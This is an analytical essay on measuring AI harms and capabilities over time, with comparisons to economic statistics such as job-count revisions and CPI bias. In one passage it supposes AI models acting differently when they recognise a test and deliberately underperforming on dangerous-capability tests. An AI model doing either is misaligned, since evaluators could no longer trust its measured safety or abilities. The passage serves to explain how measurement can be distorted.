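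They then divided the incidents by miles driven. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database has 39 incidents and the companies drove 23.4 million miles in California, a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The fitted rate fell by 0.023 per million miles each month, or 1.1 over four years. That would be a large improvement, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). The 95% interval runs from a monthly fall of about 0.065 to a rise of 0.019, so the data are also compatible with driving becoming more dangerous. The result is weaker still because the mileage covers only California, while the database also includes incidents from elsewhere.

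The incident count rose over the whole decade of data, by an estimated 44% every 37 months in the negative binomial model (p = 0.007). Abraham and colleagues also report a straight-line fit with no significant trend (p = 0.775), but the slope and variance they give imply a p-value below 0.01, so the reported p-value is probably a mistake. Their mileage data start in December 2020, so they can't tell whether more driving alone explains the rise.

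After these results, they recommend that experts judge the phase of each type of incident from the data and their own knowledge. To show how, they read the incident reports and picked out Waymo's arrival in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is a sensible way to date changes in deployment. But they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that incidents depend mainly on mileage, and an expert who starts from that assumption can't discover that the rate of harm has risen. They had also analysed the collision data, so this was not a blind test.

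Mengesha and colleagues calculate a more convincing rate by using national data for both the numerator and the denominator. They take the numerator from the crash reports that federal rules require and estimate the denominator, miles driven, from industry figures.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9-fold |
| Estimated miles | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3-fold |
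| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58-fold |

The least reliable number is the mileage for 2025, which they extrapolated from Waymo's published milestones by assuming that Waymo accounts for about 58% of all self-driving miles. That is the average of its share of miles (49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). The 2025 rate would be about 4.4 crashes per million miles at 49% and about 7.5 at 68%. Both are below the earlier rate of 9.4, so the rate falls with either share.

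### Deepfakes and the break in March 2022

There is no mandatory record of deepfakes to check incident counts against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. Recorded incidents averaged 0.2 to 0.3 a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The monthly count surged in 2023, but after adjusting for GitHub stars and searches, they placed the main break in March 2022. They conclude that deepfake harm moved permanently from a dormant state to an "endemic" one, in which it stays high.

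The quantity in which they found the break is not a rate of harm. They calculated it as

log(recorded/exposure) − log(predicted/exposure) = log(recorded/predicted).

The prediction comes from the count model, which includes a curved time trend. If harm per tool had risen steadily, the trend would have absorbed much of the rise. A break in March 2022 therefore means that incidents began to exceed a smooth curve fitted to the whole period, which could happen without any sudden change in the rate.

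The early part of the series also averages only 0.2 or 0.3 incidents a month, so most months have none, and zero has no logarithm. The level of the "dormant" period therefore depends heavily on the small number substituted for zero. The scarcity of incidents also affects the claim that a TikTok policy change in August 2020 reduced the risk (p = 0.002). Abraham and colleagues compared the three months before the change with the three months after, and at an average rate each window would have had less than one incident.

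The date of the break also moves with the settings.

| Analysis | Date given for the rise |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, 24-month half-life for stars | March 2022 |
| Sensitivity check, half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Sensitivity check, half-life of 24 months | September 2021 |
| Series divided into five periods instead of three | January 2023, start of the first clearly elevated period |

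The sensitivity check with a 24-month half-life should have reproduced the main result, but its break date is about six months earlier. The break dates also seem to lie on a five-month grid, so the method couldn't have identified the exact month.

Abraham and colleagues link the March 2022 break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion. But in their list of tools, they say that Roop "triggered the 2023 viral explosion", which would be at least nine months after the break. They list no year for FaceFusion. Researchers should look up a tool's earliest public version on GitHub before attributing a break to it. A rise in January 2023 would fit the timing of Roop's popularity better, but that date comes from only one of the alternative analyses.

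The claim of permanence is also weak. The average for the 43 months after March 2022 is high, but a separate grouping of individual months puts 13 of them in the low-risk group. From February 2025, the adjusted level in the five-period version falls almost to its long-run average, even though the raw count reaches its highest level, 13.2 a month. The adjusted level falls because the exposure index has also grown. The fall could mean less harm per deepfake made, or that stars have become a worse guide to how many deepfakes people make.

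The increase in recorded deepfake incidents is much too large to be due to chance. But we don't know how much of it comes from more deepfakes, more harm per deepfake or more reporting, because the exposure index and the adjustment for attention are both so uncertain.

### Chatbots and conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also turn their estimate of harmful chatbot conversations about self-harm into a rate. They divide it by exposure, which is the number of conversations in which US users seek support about self-harm, whether or not the chatbot responds badly.

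In January 2024, for example, ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users and about 75% of the web traffic to chatbots, which implies 187 million weekly chatbot users in total. About 18% of them, or 34 million, were in the United States. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which gives about 50,000 such conversations a week. Mengesha and colleagues assume that the chatbot responded badly in 60% of them, or 30,000. Repeating this calculation for every month gives the yearly totals.

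| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3-fold |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.67-fold |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | 0.56-fold |

The rate therefore fell to about 0.56 of its earlier value, while the number of harmful conversations rose by two thirds. The paper inverts the division, printing it as 3/1.7 (about 1.8), but its stated result of 0.55 is close to the correct one.

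Mengesha and colleagues classify such results by the direction of both trends.

| | Harm per unit of exposure rises | Harm per unit of exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falls | Concentrating | Receding |

To allow for uncertainty, they assume that the true harm figures probably lie within a factor of 2 of their estimates, and the exposure figures within a factor of 1.5. They draw random values from these ranges many times and classify each draw. If either trend is within about 5% of zero, the draw counts as Unclassifiable. In the published result, 58.6% of draws are Mitigating, 31.6% are Unclassifiable and 9.8% are Escalating.

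These figures are adjusted weights, so 58.6% is not the probability that the rate fell. Before the adjustment, the same inputs give about 82% for Mitigating, 14% for Escalating and 4% for Unclassifiable. The adjustment counts draws in opposite directions as evidence that the direction is unknown and moves part of their weight to Unclassifiable.

The random draws also treat errors in harm and exposure as independent, which they aren't, because the number of users, the US share and the 0.15% appear in both quantities. These cancel when we divide harm by exposure, leaving only the assumed share of harmful answers, averaged over each year with more weight on busy months. The 60% for 2024 is therefore an assumption, and the whole decline comes from the lower shares assumed for the last five months of 2025 (20% in August and September, and 8% from October).

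These shares come from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations, which it selected because they were likely to produce bad answers. OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use, so the real number of harmful conversations could be far below 4 million. This alone wouldn't change the trend. If every share were ten times too high, the rate would still fall to 0.56 of its earlier value.

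The trend depends on how much the answers improved. The assumed fall from 20% to 8% in October fits OpenAI's figures well. In automated tests, the new version of GPT-5 failed to comply with the desired behaviour in 9% of cases, compared with 23% for the August version, and OpenAI estimated 65% fewer non-compliant answers in real use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October, so it was in place for nearly the whole quarter.

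The overall fall from 60% to 8% has less support. That would mean 87% fewer bad answers, but clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found 52% fewer. Mengesha and colleagues also apply the improvement to all chatbots, although only OpenAI had published suitable data and its share of traffic had dropped to about 60%. Rebuilding their monthly estimate with other assumptions gives a range of results.

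| Assumption about harmful answers | Harmful share in 2025 | Relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 33% | 0.56 |
| ChatGPT improves as published; other chatbots stay at 60% | 44% | 0.73 |
| All chatbots stay at 60% until October, then give 52% fewer | 49% | 0.81 |
| Only ChatGPT improves, by 52% from October | 53% | 0.89 |

The rate falls in every row, but the drop ranges from 11% to 44%. With the third row's figure and the original uncertainty factors, the weight for Mitigating drops from 58.6% to about 18%, and the weight for Unclassifiable rises to 72%. There is good evidence that ChatGPT improved in October, but much weaker evidence that chatbots as a whole became much safer in 2025. A new chatbot that handled such conversations badly could have offset part of ChatGPT's improvement.

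### When to abstain

Sometimes it is better not to estimate a trend. Mengesha and colleagues use direct measurements where they exist, then fall back on combinations of proxies, and then on expert judgement. They give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They also give none when they can't tell whether harm or exposure grew faster, as happened in three of their cases.

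| Question | Evidence on harm | Evidence on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Data breaches from AI-enabled attacks on large financial firms | Recorded breaches fell from 117 to 50, but rose from 927 to 1,300 across the whole sector | No count of attempted attacks |
| Wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors | A few documented cases a year, mostly from the press and lawsuits | Last survey of police use dates from 2020 |
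| Losses from deepfake investment scams | Complaints about all investment fraud rose from 48,000 to 73,000 | No count of attempted scams |

In the first case, we can't even tell whether harm rose or fell. Most of the breached financial organisations in the data were of unknown size, so the fall among large firms could easily be noise. Attempts at deliberate harm are also hard to count, because attackers don't announce them and victims rarely report the ones that fail. A fourfold rise in successful scams could mean that scams became more convincing, or that criminals sent four times as many.

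The self-driving, deepfake and self-harm cases suggest three more reasons to abstain: the numerator and denominator cover different places or events and nobody can match them, a change in reporting rules or media attention could plausibly explain the whole trend, or the trend's direction changes under another reasonable exposure measure or model. If only the size changes, as in the self-harm estimate, the researcher can report the direction with a range.

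Comparing two yearly totals can also mislead if harm rose and fell within a year. Suppose harm per use doubles in the spring and returns to normal by the autumn. The yearly figures would show only a moderate increase, even though the rise had already ended. Monthly data would reveal this, but most kinds of AI harm have too few recorded incidents to calculate a monthly rate.

A researcher who abstains from estimating a rate should still publish the lower bound from documented cases and name the missing figures that would settle the question, since abstaining doesn't mean that harm is absent or stable. For police facial recognition, those figures would be the annual number of searches by state and local forces and the number of mistaken arrests that resulted.

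## What economic statistics have that AI data lack

Nobody had a count of all police facial recognition searches. Statistical offices can often get complete counts because the law requires people to supply the data. Their figures still contain serious errors, which economists have spent decades trying to measure.

### How the United States counts jobs

US employment figures have most of the advantages that AI data lack. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates employment every month from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. Once a year it checks this estimate against a nearly complete count, taken mainly from tax records that nearly all employers must file. The bureau's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that the survey overstated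 employment in March 2026 by 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. The average correction over the last ten years was 0.2%.

The survey overestimated employment by about 155,000 jobs in retail and underestimated it by about 135,000 in transport and warehousing. These errors largely cancelled out, so the total was more accurate than its parts.

BLS also knows which employers exist, so it can choose a sample that represents them. Nobody has a list of all the tasks that people might give an AI model, so benchmark developers choose tasks that they can write and grade. The standard error of a benchmark score doesn't measure how well those tasks represent real work.

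| | Economic statistics | AI data |
|---|---|---|
| Power to collect | Employers must file the records behind the annual jobs count | Developers mostly choose what to publish |
| Population | A nearly complete list of employers | No list of tasks, uses or harmful events |
| Common unit | Money | Points, hours or entries, with no agreed way to add them |
| Length of record | US output for every quarter since 1947 | A few dozen record-setting models |
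| Revisions | Mostly on dates announced in advance | Whenever someone finds an error |
| Who measures | Agencies independent of the businesses they survey | Developers, or testers who may need their money or access |

Statisticians can add haircuts to steel because market prices show what buyers will pay for each. Even so, the total depends on which year's prices they use. Suppose a country makes one computer at $100 and 100 loaves of bread at $1 each. The next year it makes four computers at $25 each and the same amount of bread. Output grows by 150% at the first year's prices, from $200 to $500, but by only 60% at the second year's, from $125 to $200. AI researchers have no prices for weighing a point in coding against a point in mathematics, so they can't calculate even a range like this.

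Economic series are also much longer. US output has 318 quarterly values from the start of 1947 to the middle of 2026, whereas Ge and colleagues fitted their curves to 15 record-setting models. Those models also aren't independent observations, because each developer builds on its earlier work and borrows ideas from its rivals. But economists have small samples for some questions too. The United States had only 12 recessions between 1948 and 2020, which isn't many for testing a theory about what causes them.

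Revisions to official economic statistics are easier to follow than changes to AI scores because most of them come on a schedule. *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank* (Croushore and Stark, 2000) describes the schedule for US output in the first quarter of 2000. The first estimate appeared on 27 April, with revisions in May, June and July and then every July for three years. AI developers can change a published score within hours, as OpenAI did after launching Astra.

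Economists can also sometimes check one measure against another. The Philadelphia Fed's *Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* includes both gross domestic product and gross domestic income. These are equal in principle, because one person's spending is another person's income. Statisticians estimate them from largely independent sources, so the gap between them gives a rough idea of the errors. Researchers can't check the ECI against METR's time horizons this way, because the two measure different things and there is no theory of how they should be related.

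A statistical agency that is independent of business can still face political pressure. The Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says* reports that President Trump fired the head of BLS in August 2025, after a monthly report revised earlier job gains downwards. Statisticians who fear for their jobs may become reluctant to publish such revisions.

### How wrong economic figures can be

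The 911,000 in that headline was BLS's preliminary estimate, from September 2025, of how much it had overstated employment in March 2025. Continuum Economics' *U.S. March 2026 Non-Farm Payroll Benchmark Revised Down by a Marginal 79k* gives the final correction as 862,000, while Sheehan's *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000* gives it as 898,000. The figures probably differ because only one is seasonally adjusted.

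A small error in a level can be a large error in a change. An error of 911,000 jobs is only about 0.6% of all US jobs, but if employment grows by 1% in a year, or about 1.6 million jobs, it is more than half of the growth.

Oskar Morgenstern, a founder of game theory, thought that economists trusted their data far too much. *Economic observations* (2013), a blog post that quotes his book *On the Accuracy of Economic Observations*, reports his view that national income figures were probably uncertain by 10 to 15%. According to Econlib, he pointed out that advisers still proposed policies because of shifts of 1% or less.

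Morgenstern also compared three agencies' official counts of US employment outside agriculture in 1950, which were 52.3, 45.2 and 34.3 million. (The blog post prints these figures as percentages, but they fit the differences Morgenstern describes only if they are millions of people.) Each count was defensible, since the agencies used different methods. He wanted agencies to publish an error estimate with every economic statistic (CFA Institute, 2016).

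A reviewer in The New York Review of Books replied in 1964 that growth figures could be more reliable than levels, because most sources of error change slowly. Suppose true income rises from 100 to 110, and the first estimate is 92. The second estimate would probably be between 101 and 103, so estimated growth would be 10 to 12%, close to the true 10%. If errors could swing freely from year to year, the second estimate might instead be 119, implying growth of 29%.

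This argument also applies to METR's doubling time, which would stay the same if all its task lengths were 30% too long. But it only works for errors that stay about the same size. The Boskin Commission's *Toward A More Accurate Measure Of The Cost Of Living* (1996) describes an error that grows every year. The commission, appointed by a US Senate committee, estimated that the consumer price index (CPI) overstated the rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 1.6.

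After ten years, a bias of 1.1 points makes the price level about 11% too high. It also distorts measured growth. If wages and the CPI both rise by 3% a year, workers seem no better off, although their real wages are rising by about 1.1% a year.

The commission found several causes. The CPI followed a fixed basket of goods, so it missed what people saved by switching to cheaper goods, and it didn't properly allow for the move to discount shops. It also measured quality improvements inaccurately and added new products late.

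By June 1999, BLS had made seven changes to its method, according to *Consumer Price Index*, a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Such changes can lower measured inflation without any change in what shops charge. *The Boskin Commission Report*, Gordon's retrospective ten years after the commission's report, therefore separates the bias in 1995–96 from the bias that remained after the improvements. AI researchers should make the same distinction when a tester corrects a benchmark.

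### Chain-linking

A basket of goods goes out of date as people change what they buy. When statisticians introduce a new basket, they price both baskets in at least one common period and join the two series there, which is called chain-linking. The invented example below has two common years, so the series could be joined in either.

| Year | Old basket | New basket | Joined in 2025 | Joined in 2024 |
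|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | – | 100 | 100 |
| 2024 | 110 | 96 | 110 | 110 |
| 2025 | 120 | 100 | 120 | 114.6 |
| 2026 | – | 105 | 126 | 120.3 |

Joining the series in 2025 gives 120 × 105/100, or 126, for 2026. Joining them in 2024 gives 110 × 105/96, or 120.3, because the new basket rose more slowly than the old one between 2024 and 2025.

Economists can link price indexes with different baskets through a year that both cover. AI researchers can similarly link benchmarks through a model tested on both, but METR's old and new task suites show where this method fails. The simplest way to link them would be to multiply every old time horizon by the ratio of one shared model's new result to its old result.

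| Shared model | Old suite | New suite | Ratio | New value for a model with 100 minutes on the old suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.65 | 65 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 1.55 | 155 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 1.11 | 111 minutes |

The result depends on the choice of model even more than the price index does on the choice of year. Ho and colleagues avoid choosing one model by fitting all the shared models at once, but the spacing they get then depends on the curve they assume. A shared model helps only if neither of its scores is close to 0% or 100%.

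Chain-linking also carries old errors forward. Until the early 1980s, the CPI measured homeowners' costs partly by house prices and mortgage rates. BLS then switched to what it would cost them to rent their homes, first in its main index and, in 1985, in the index that determines Social Security pensions. It didn't recalculate the earlier years, so the new method started from the level the old one had reached. An experimental index that used rents throughout showed that the pension index was 4.7% too high in 1984. The Boskin Commission cites a Treasury estimate that this error had added $271 billion to the federal debt by 1996, including interest.

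### Adjusting prices for quality

Hedonic adjustment separates changes in price from changes in quality. Suppose a shop replaces a $1,000 laptop with one that costs $1,100 and has twice the memory. Statisticians compare many laptops on sale at the same time and find that the extra memory typically adds $150 to the price. They subtract this from the new price, which leaves $950. The quality-adjusted price has therefore fallen by 5%, although the listed price rose by 10%.

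AI researchers could use the same method to measure how quickly a given level of ability becomes cheaper. Suppose a developer's model has an ECI of 140 and costs $10 per million tokens, and its replacement has an ECI of 150 and costs $12. If models on sale at the time typically cost twice as much for every ten extra points, the new model's price adjusted to an ECI of 140 is $6, so the price of constant ability has fallen by 40%.

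But customers want finished tasks, not tokens. If the new model uses three times as many tokens per task, the adjusted price per task rises by 80%, from $10 to $18 (3 × $6), even though the adjusted price per token fell by 40%.

The market for AI models also makes the estimates less reliable. Only a few companies sell the best models, and a company may charge less than its costs to win customers, so prices don't reliably show what buyers would pay for extra ability. A buyer can check how much memory a laptop has, but a benchmark score is only indirect evidence of quality. If a developer trains a model specifically for the benchmark, the hedonic method will count the higher score as a real improvement and exaggerate the fall in price.

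A second use would be to correct scores for the harness by estimating how many points it typically adds and subtracting them. But the effect isn't constant. On ARC-AGI-3, the same change of harness added more than twice as many points to Astra's score at low reasoning effort as at maximum effort. A correction estimated at one effort level would be badly wrong at the other, so rerunning the models is safer.

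### Keeping every vintage

A real-time archive stores every vintage (dated version) of a series. Croushore and Stark's archive has quarterly vintages since November 1965, and most of its series go back to 1947. They use US growth in the first quarter of 1977 to show how much revisions can change one number. The last column below adds an invented forecast of 5.5%.

| Vintage | Recorded growth, annual rate | Forecast of 5.5% |
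|---|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2% | 0.3 points too high |
| August 1977 | 7.5% | 2.0 points too low |
| August 1979 | 8.9% | 3.4 points too low |
| Late 1980 | 9.6% | 4.1 points too low |
| February 1986 | 5.6% | 0.1 points too low |
| May 2000 | 5.0% | 0.5 points too high |

The forecast looks good at first, then very bad, then good again. A forecaster should therefore state in advance which vintage of the data to judge the forecast against.

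Some research findings change much less with newer data than single growth rates do. In 1990, the economists Finn Kydland and Ed Prescott published a correlation of −0.55 between prices and output. With newer data, Croushore and Stark got −0.66, which is slightly stronger but leads to the same conclusion.

They also note that the archive would have been easy to build if someone had saved the data as time went on. Instead, they and their assistants spent years typing in numbers from old printed documents. They added a figure only once they were sure when it had become public, because even one figure published later would give a forecaster information nobody had at the time.

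AI researchers can avoid most of this work by saving a dated copy of each series now, as the AI Incident Database does every week. But saved scores can show only that a number changed. To find out why, a researcher may also need the tasks, the harness and the model's answers. Outsiders can't archive many of the tasks, because testers keep them private to prevent developers from training on them. The tester could keep the complete record and let an independent auditor inspect it.

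The Boskin Commission suggested that BLS publish two price indices, a timely monthly one and another revised every year to add new goods and extend their history backwards. The same approach would suit AI indices. The ECI resembles the second index, because Epoch AI recalculates all its scores together. A frozen series of each model's first published score would give forecasters a fixed target, while the revised series would be better for studying long-term trends.

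### Tests and models that shape each other

AI developers try to raise their benchmark scores, and benchmark authors often choose questions that current models fail. In contrast, shops don't set the price of bread to influence the CPI, and statisticians don't choose goods because their prices have stayed low.

Choosing questions in this way can make a model appear to improve when it has not. Suppose an author writes 1,000 questions. The best current model always answers 300 of them correctly, answers another 200 correctly half the time and never answers the other 500 correctly. If it gets 400 right in one trial and the author discards those, the remaining 600 will include 100 that the model sometimes gets right but happened to miss. On the next run, the same model will get about half of those 100 right, which raises its score on the 600 questions from 0% to about 8%.

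The selection lowers this model's score more than it lowers other models' scores. Suppose a second model would also have scored 40% on the original questions, but its successes are independent of the first model's. It would score about 40% on the remaining questions. If the second model came out later, a chart would show a jump from 8% to 40% between two models that did equally well on the original set. Real models tend to fail similar questions, so the effect would usually be smaller. The author could avoid most of it by choosing questions without testing them on any model that will later appear in the series.

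Training for tests distorts the trend in an index when the amount of such training changes. Suppose an index averages ten benchmarks and developers train specifically for three of them, adding 15 points to each. The index is then 4.5 points too high. If developers do this to the same extent every year, the error stays constant and the trend is unaffected. If they train for six benchmarks the next year, the index rises by another 4.5 points without any general improvement. The 1964 reviewer's defence of growth figures therefore works less well for AI, because developers can change how much they train for tests with each new model.

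Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. For example, a model might take a forbidden action in 5% of ordinary tasks but never in a test it recognises.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions in ordinary use | 5% | 5% |
| Tests it recognises | 40% | 80% |
| Forbidden actions measured in tests | 3% | 1% |

The measured rate falls by two thirds, although the newer model is no safer in use. A model could also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which would make those abilities look weaker than they are.

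Deception also affects economic statistics, and Morgenstern's list of ten sources of error includes lies and hidden information. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen's software reduced its diesel cars' emissions during official tests. Measurements on the road helped reveal that the cars emitted more in ordinary driving. The equivalent for AI would be to compare test results with a random sample of ordinary use, but developers keep most of that data private, partly to protect their customers. An outside auditor with access to a sample could publish how often a behavior occurs without publishing the conversations.

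### What AI researchers can do that economists can't

The first item on Morgenstern's list is the lack of designed experiments. AI researchers have a large advantage here because they can run the same model on the same tasks and change only the harness, as ARC Prize did with Astra. Economists can't rerun a past year with a better questionnaire or a different interest rate.

Testers can also start every run of a model from the same state, whereas people who retake a test may remember the questions or get tired. Averaging repeated runs reduces the random error. If a model has a 50% chance of passing each of 50 tasks, one run has a standard error of 7 percentage points, and the average of 16 runs has a standard error of less than 2. Repeated runs also show how much of the uncertainty comes from the model, though they don't make the tasks more representative.

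AI researchers can create an overlap after the fact, which is the most useful advantage for a time series. They can run a 2023 model on a 2026 benchmark the same week they design it, whereas a statistician designing a price basket in 2026 can't recover 2023 prices that nobody recorded. If the older model hasn't changed since its original training, its training data can't have included the new questions, so prior exposure can't inflate its score as it can for later models.

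This works only if the old model is still available. Developers withdraw models, and they may change the software around a model without changing its name. Researchers can keep an exact copy of any model that is available to download. A tester could store about 20 such models, from different years and with different abilities, and run all of them on every new benchmark and harness. But downloadable models usually trail the best private ones, so joining series for the most capable models would still require developers to keep their old models available for testing.

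## Testing a theory against the series before reasoning from it

Several theories usually fit the data that suggested them, even when researchers collected the data carefully. To choose between two theories, a researcher has to find a future value that the theories predict differently and write down both predictions before anyone knows the result.

### Writing the test down

The AI Incident Database recorded about 149 incidents for 2023, 233 for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of about 55% a year.

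One theory is that recorded incidents grow in proportion to the use of AI, while harm per use and the chance that an incident is reported stay roughly constant. A rival theory is that the count depends mainly on how many entries a small group of contributors and editors can handle, and that this number rises by a similar amount each year. If the first theory is right, the count should keep growing at the same percentage rate, to about 880 incidents in 2027. If the rival is right, it should keep rising by about 107 a year, to 575 in 2027.

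| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Theory | Incidents grow in proportion to AI use |
| Rival | Contributors' and editors' capacity limits the count |
| Series and dating rule | AI Incident Database, all incidents, by date of event |
| Data used to make the predictions | Annual counts for 2023 to 2025 |
| Deadline for writing the test | 31 December 2026 |
| Predicted count for 2027 | Theory: 880; rival: 575 |
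| Vintage for the result | First weekly copy after 1 July 2028 |
| Counts against the theory | Fewer than 650 |
| Counts against the rival | More than 780 |
| Undecided | 650 to 780 |
| Test is void if | The database changes its definition of an incident or imports another collection |

Both theories predict that the count will rise, so a rise alone can't distinguish between them. The six-month wait after the end of 2027 leaves time for late reports, and the undecided range allows for incidents that come in clusters. The last row matters because a researcher who dislikes a result can nearly always find a reason to discard it afterwards.

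A count of 880 wouldn't establish the first theory, since the editors might have doubled their capacity with new software. But the first theory also predicts that AI use grew by about 55% a year, and the rival predicts a growing backlog of submissions. Checking both predictions would give better evidence about the cause than the count does.

### Why two rising series correlate

A tempting way to test whether more capable AI causes more incidents is to compare the two series directly.

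| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest ECI score by the end of the year | 125.8 | 142.7 | 154.7 |
| Gain in ECI | – | 16.9 | 12.0 |
| Recorded incidents | 149 | 233 | 362 |
| Rise in incidents | – | 84 | 129 |

(Epoch AI later put the 2023 record at 126.2, which makes little difference here.)

The correlation between the ECI and the number of incidents is 0.98. But the yearly gain in the ECI shrank while the yearly rise in incidents grew. If each extra point of capability added a fixed number of incidents, we would expect the yearly rise in incidents to have shrunk too.

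A high correlation is weak evidence here because any two series that rise steadily will correlate, whatever makes them rise. In 1926, the statistician Udny Yule gave the example of the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages held in the Church of England. Both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95, although nobody would suggest that church weddings caused deaths.

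Series without a steady trend can mislead in the same way. In 1974, the economists Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of independent random walks, series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. A standard significance test indicated a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs, instead of the intended 5%. This problem, called spurious regression, arises because the test treats each observation as new evidence, although neighbouring values in a random walk share nearly all their history.

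The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. Suppose two unrelated series follow the straight lines

x = a + bt and y = c + dt,

plus some independent noise. Their levels will correlate strongly because both depend on t. The change from one year to the next is b in the first series and d in the second, plus noise, so the shared dependence on time disappears.

But three years of data provide only two changes per series, and a correlation based on two points is always 1 or −1 if both quantities vary. Here it is −1, which is no better evidence that capable models prevent incidents than the earlier 0.98 was that they cause them. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 between the changes would take about 29 pairs, or 29 years of annual data. Monthly data would provide enough pairs in two and a half years, but in many months nobody releases a better model, so the ECI record doesn't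 change.

Taking differences also makes measurement errors matter more, as with the jobs figures, so it can hide a real relationship, especially if capability affects harm only after a long delay.

Comparing different kinds of incident may be more useful. If better models cause more harm, voice-cloning fraud should grow fastest after voice cloning improves, while wrongful arrests from older facial recognition systems should follow a different path. This comparison still needs a correction for exposure, but it doesn't depend on the general rise in almost everything to do with AI since 2023.

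### Whether measurement can come before theory

Economists argued in the 1940s about whether they could collect a useful series before forming a theory of what caused it. In *Measuring Business Cycles*, Burns and Mitchell (1946) chose to observe the ups and downs of the economy closely before trying again to explain them. They already had more than 800 monthly and quarterly series for the United States. They thought theorists often built explanations on simplified assumptions that made the explanations impossible to test against real data.

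Burns and Mitchell planned to use existing theories to decide which activities were worth studying. They also warned that an investigator who finds facts consistent with one hypothesis should check whether those facts fit other hypotheses equally well.

Koopmans (1947), in *Measurement Without Theory*, compared the approach of Burns and Mitchell's *Measuring Business Cycles* to Kepler's work in astronomy. Kepler found simple regularities in the movements of the planets, and Newton later explained them with a general law of gravity. Koopmans accepted that finding regularities first had worked in astronomy, but he thought economists should develop measurement and theory together.

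One of Koopmans's objections was to the choice of data. Burns and Mitchell had looked for long-term changes in business cycles in seven series, including pig iron production and railroad stock prices, and had justified the selection in a few lines. Koopmans argued that nobody can tell which series are relevant without some idea of what causes economic fluctuations and how they affect society. Large swings in short-term interest rates, for example, may not matter much if employment stays stable.

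Fucidji and Neris, in *Another look at Wesley C. Mitchell’s Economic Methodology*, consider this criticism unfair because Burns and Mitchell had studied at least nine theories before choosing their variables. They are right that the choice wasn't naive, but Koopmans asked for an argument that readers could check. Someone who publishes an AI index should likewise give readers a reason for including each benchmark, beyond the fact that scores were available.

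Koopmans also noticed that Burns and Mitchell's measurements relied on an implicit theory. Comparing every series with a single "reference cycle" assumes that one basic pattern lies behind all the fluctuations. Koopmans likened this to the psychologist Charles Spearman's idea that a single mental factor contributes to all abilities. The ECI rests on a very similar assumption, since it gives each model one capability number. That assumption may be a good first approximation, but an index built on it can't also serve as evidence for it.

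His second objection was that regularities alone can't guide policy. He called a regularity without a known cause "an instrument of unknown reliability", because the behaviour that produces it may change. METR's doubling time has the same weakness. If a government limited spending on computer chips, we couldn't use the past trend to predict how much longer the next doubling would take.

Koopmans's third argument was that assumptions allow researchers to extract more information from the same data. He acknowledged that this information is only as good as the assumptions, and that researchers often can't test them with the same data. Epoch AI accepts this trade-off when it uses the logistic curve to turn a ranking of models into distances between them.

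The economist Rutledge Vining defended Burns and Mitchell in 1949. Khan (2024), in *Spatiality and Exploratory Data Analysis in the Theorizing of Routledge Vining*, quotes him calling their book a work of "discovery and hypothesis-seeking". Vining thought it made little sense to judge a search for hypotheses by its statistical efficiency, a standard for estimating and testing. He added that nobody had yet published the behavioural equations that Koopmans wanted economists to use. Koopmans conceded that it might not be possible to describe every such search as a choice from a list drawn up in advance.

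Vining was right that a researcher who looks only for patterns that an existing theory predicts will miss the others. But searching also produces false patterns. Someone who tries 20 unrelated explanations, each with a 5% chance of looking significant by luck, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that does.

In their own book, for example, Burns and Mitchell found that many business cycles had sharp peaks and troughs instead of smooth curves. Koopmans pointed out that they had located each peak at the highest value, where random errors tend to be positive, and each trough at the lowest, where they tend to be negative. This would make the turning points look sharper than they were. Record scores on AI benchmarks are too high on average for the same reason. Koopmans didn't dismiss the finding altogether, because other evidence in the book suggested that many peaks really were sharp.

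We can therefore accept Vining's defence of exploration and still require a separate test. If we drew a theory from the counts for 2023 to 2025, we can't also use those counts to confirm it.

The history of thermometers shows how measurement and theory can improve each other when neither is reliable at the start. As the philosopher Hasok Chang explains in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), a mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands evenly with temperature, but checking this seems to require a thermometer that already works. Early investigators started from their sense of hot and cold and built instruments that roughly agreed with it. They then trusted the instruments enough to correct their senses.

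In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without relying on a theory of heat: he built several of the same type and checked whether they agreed. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed much more closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then used the new theory of heat to define a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular substance.

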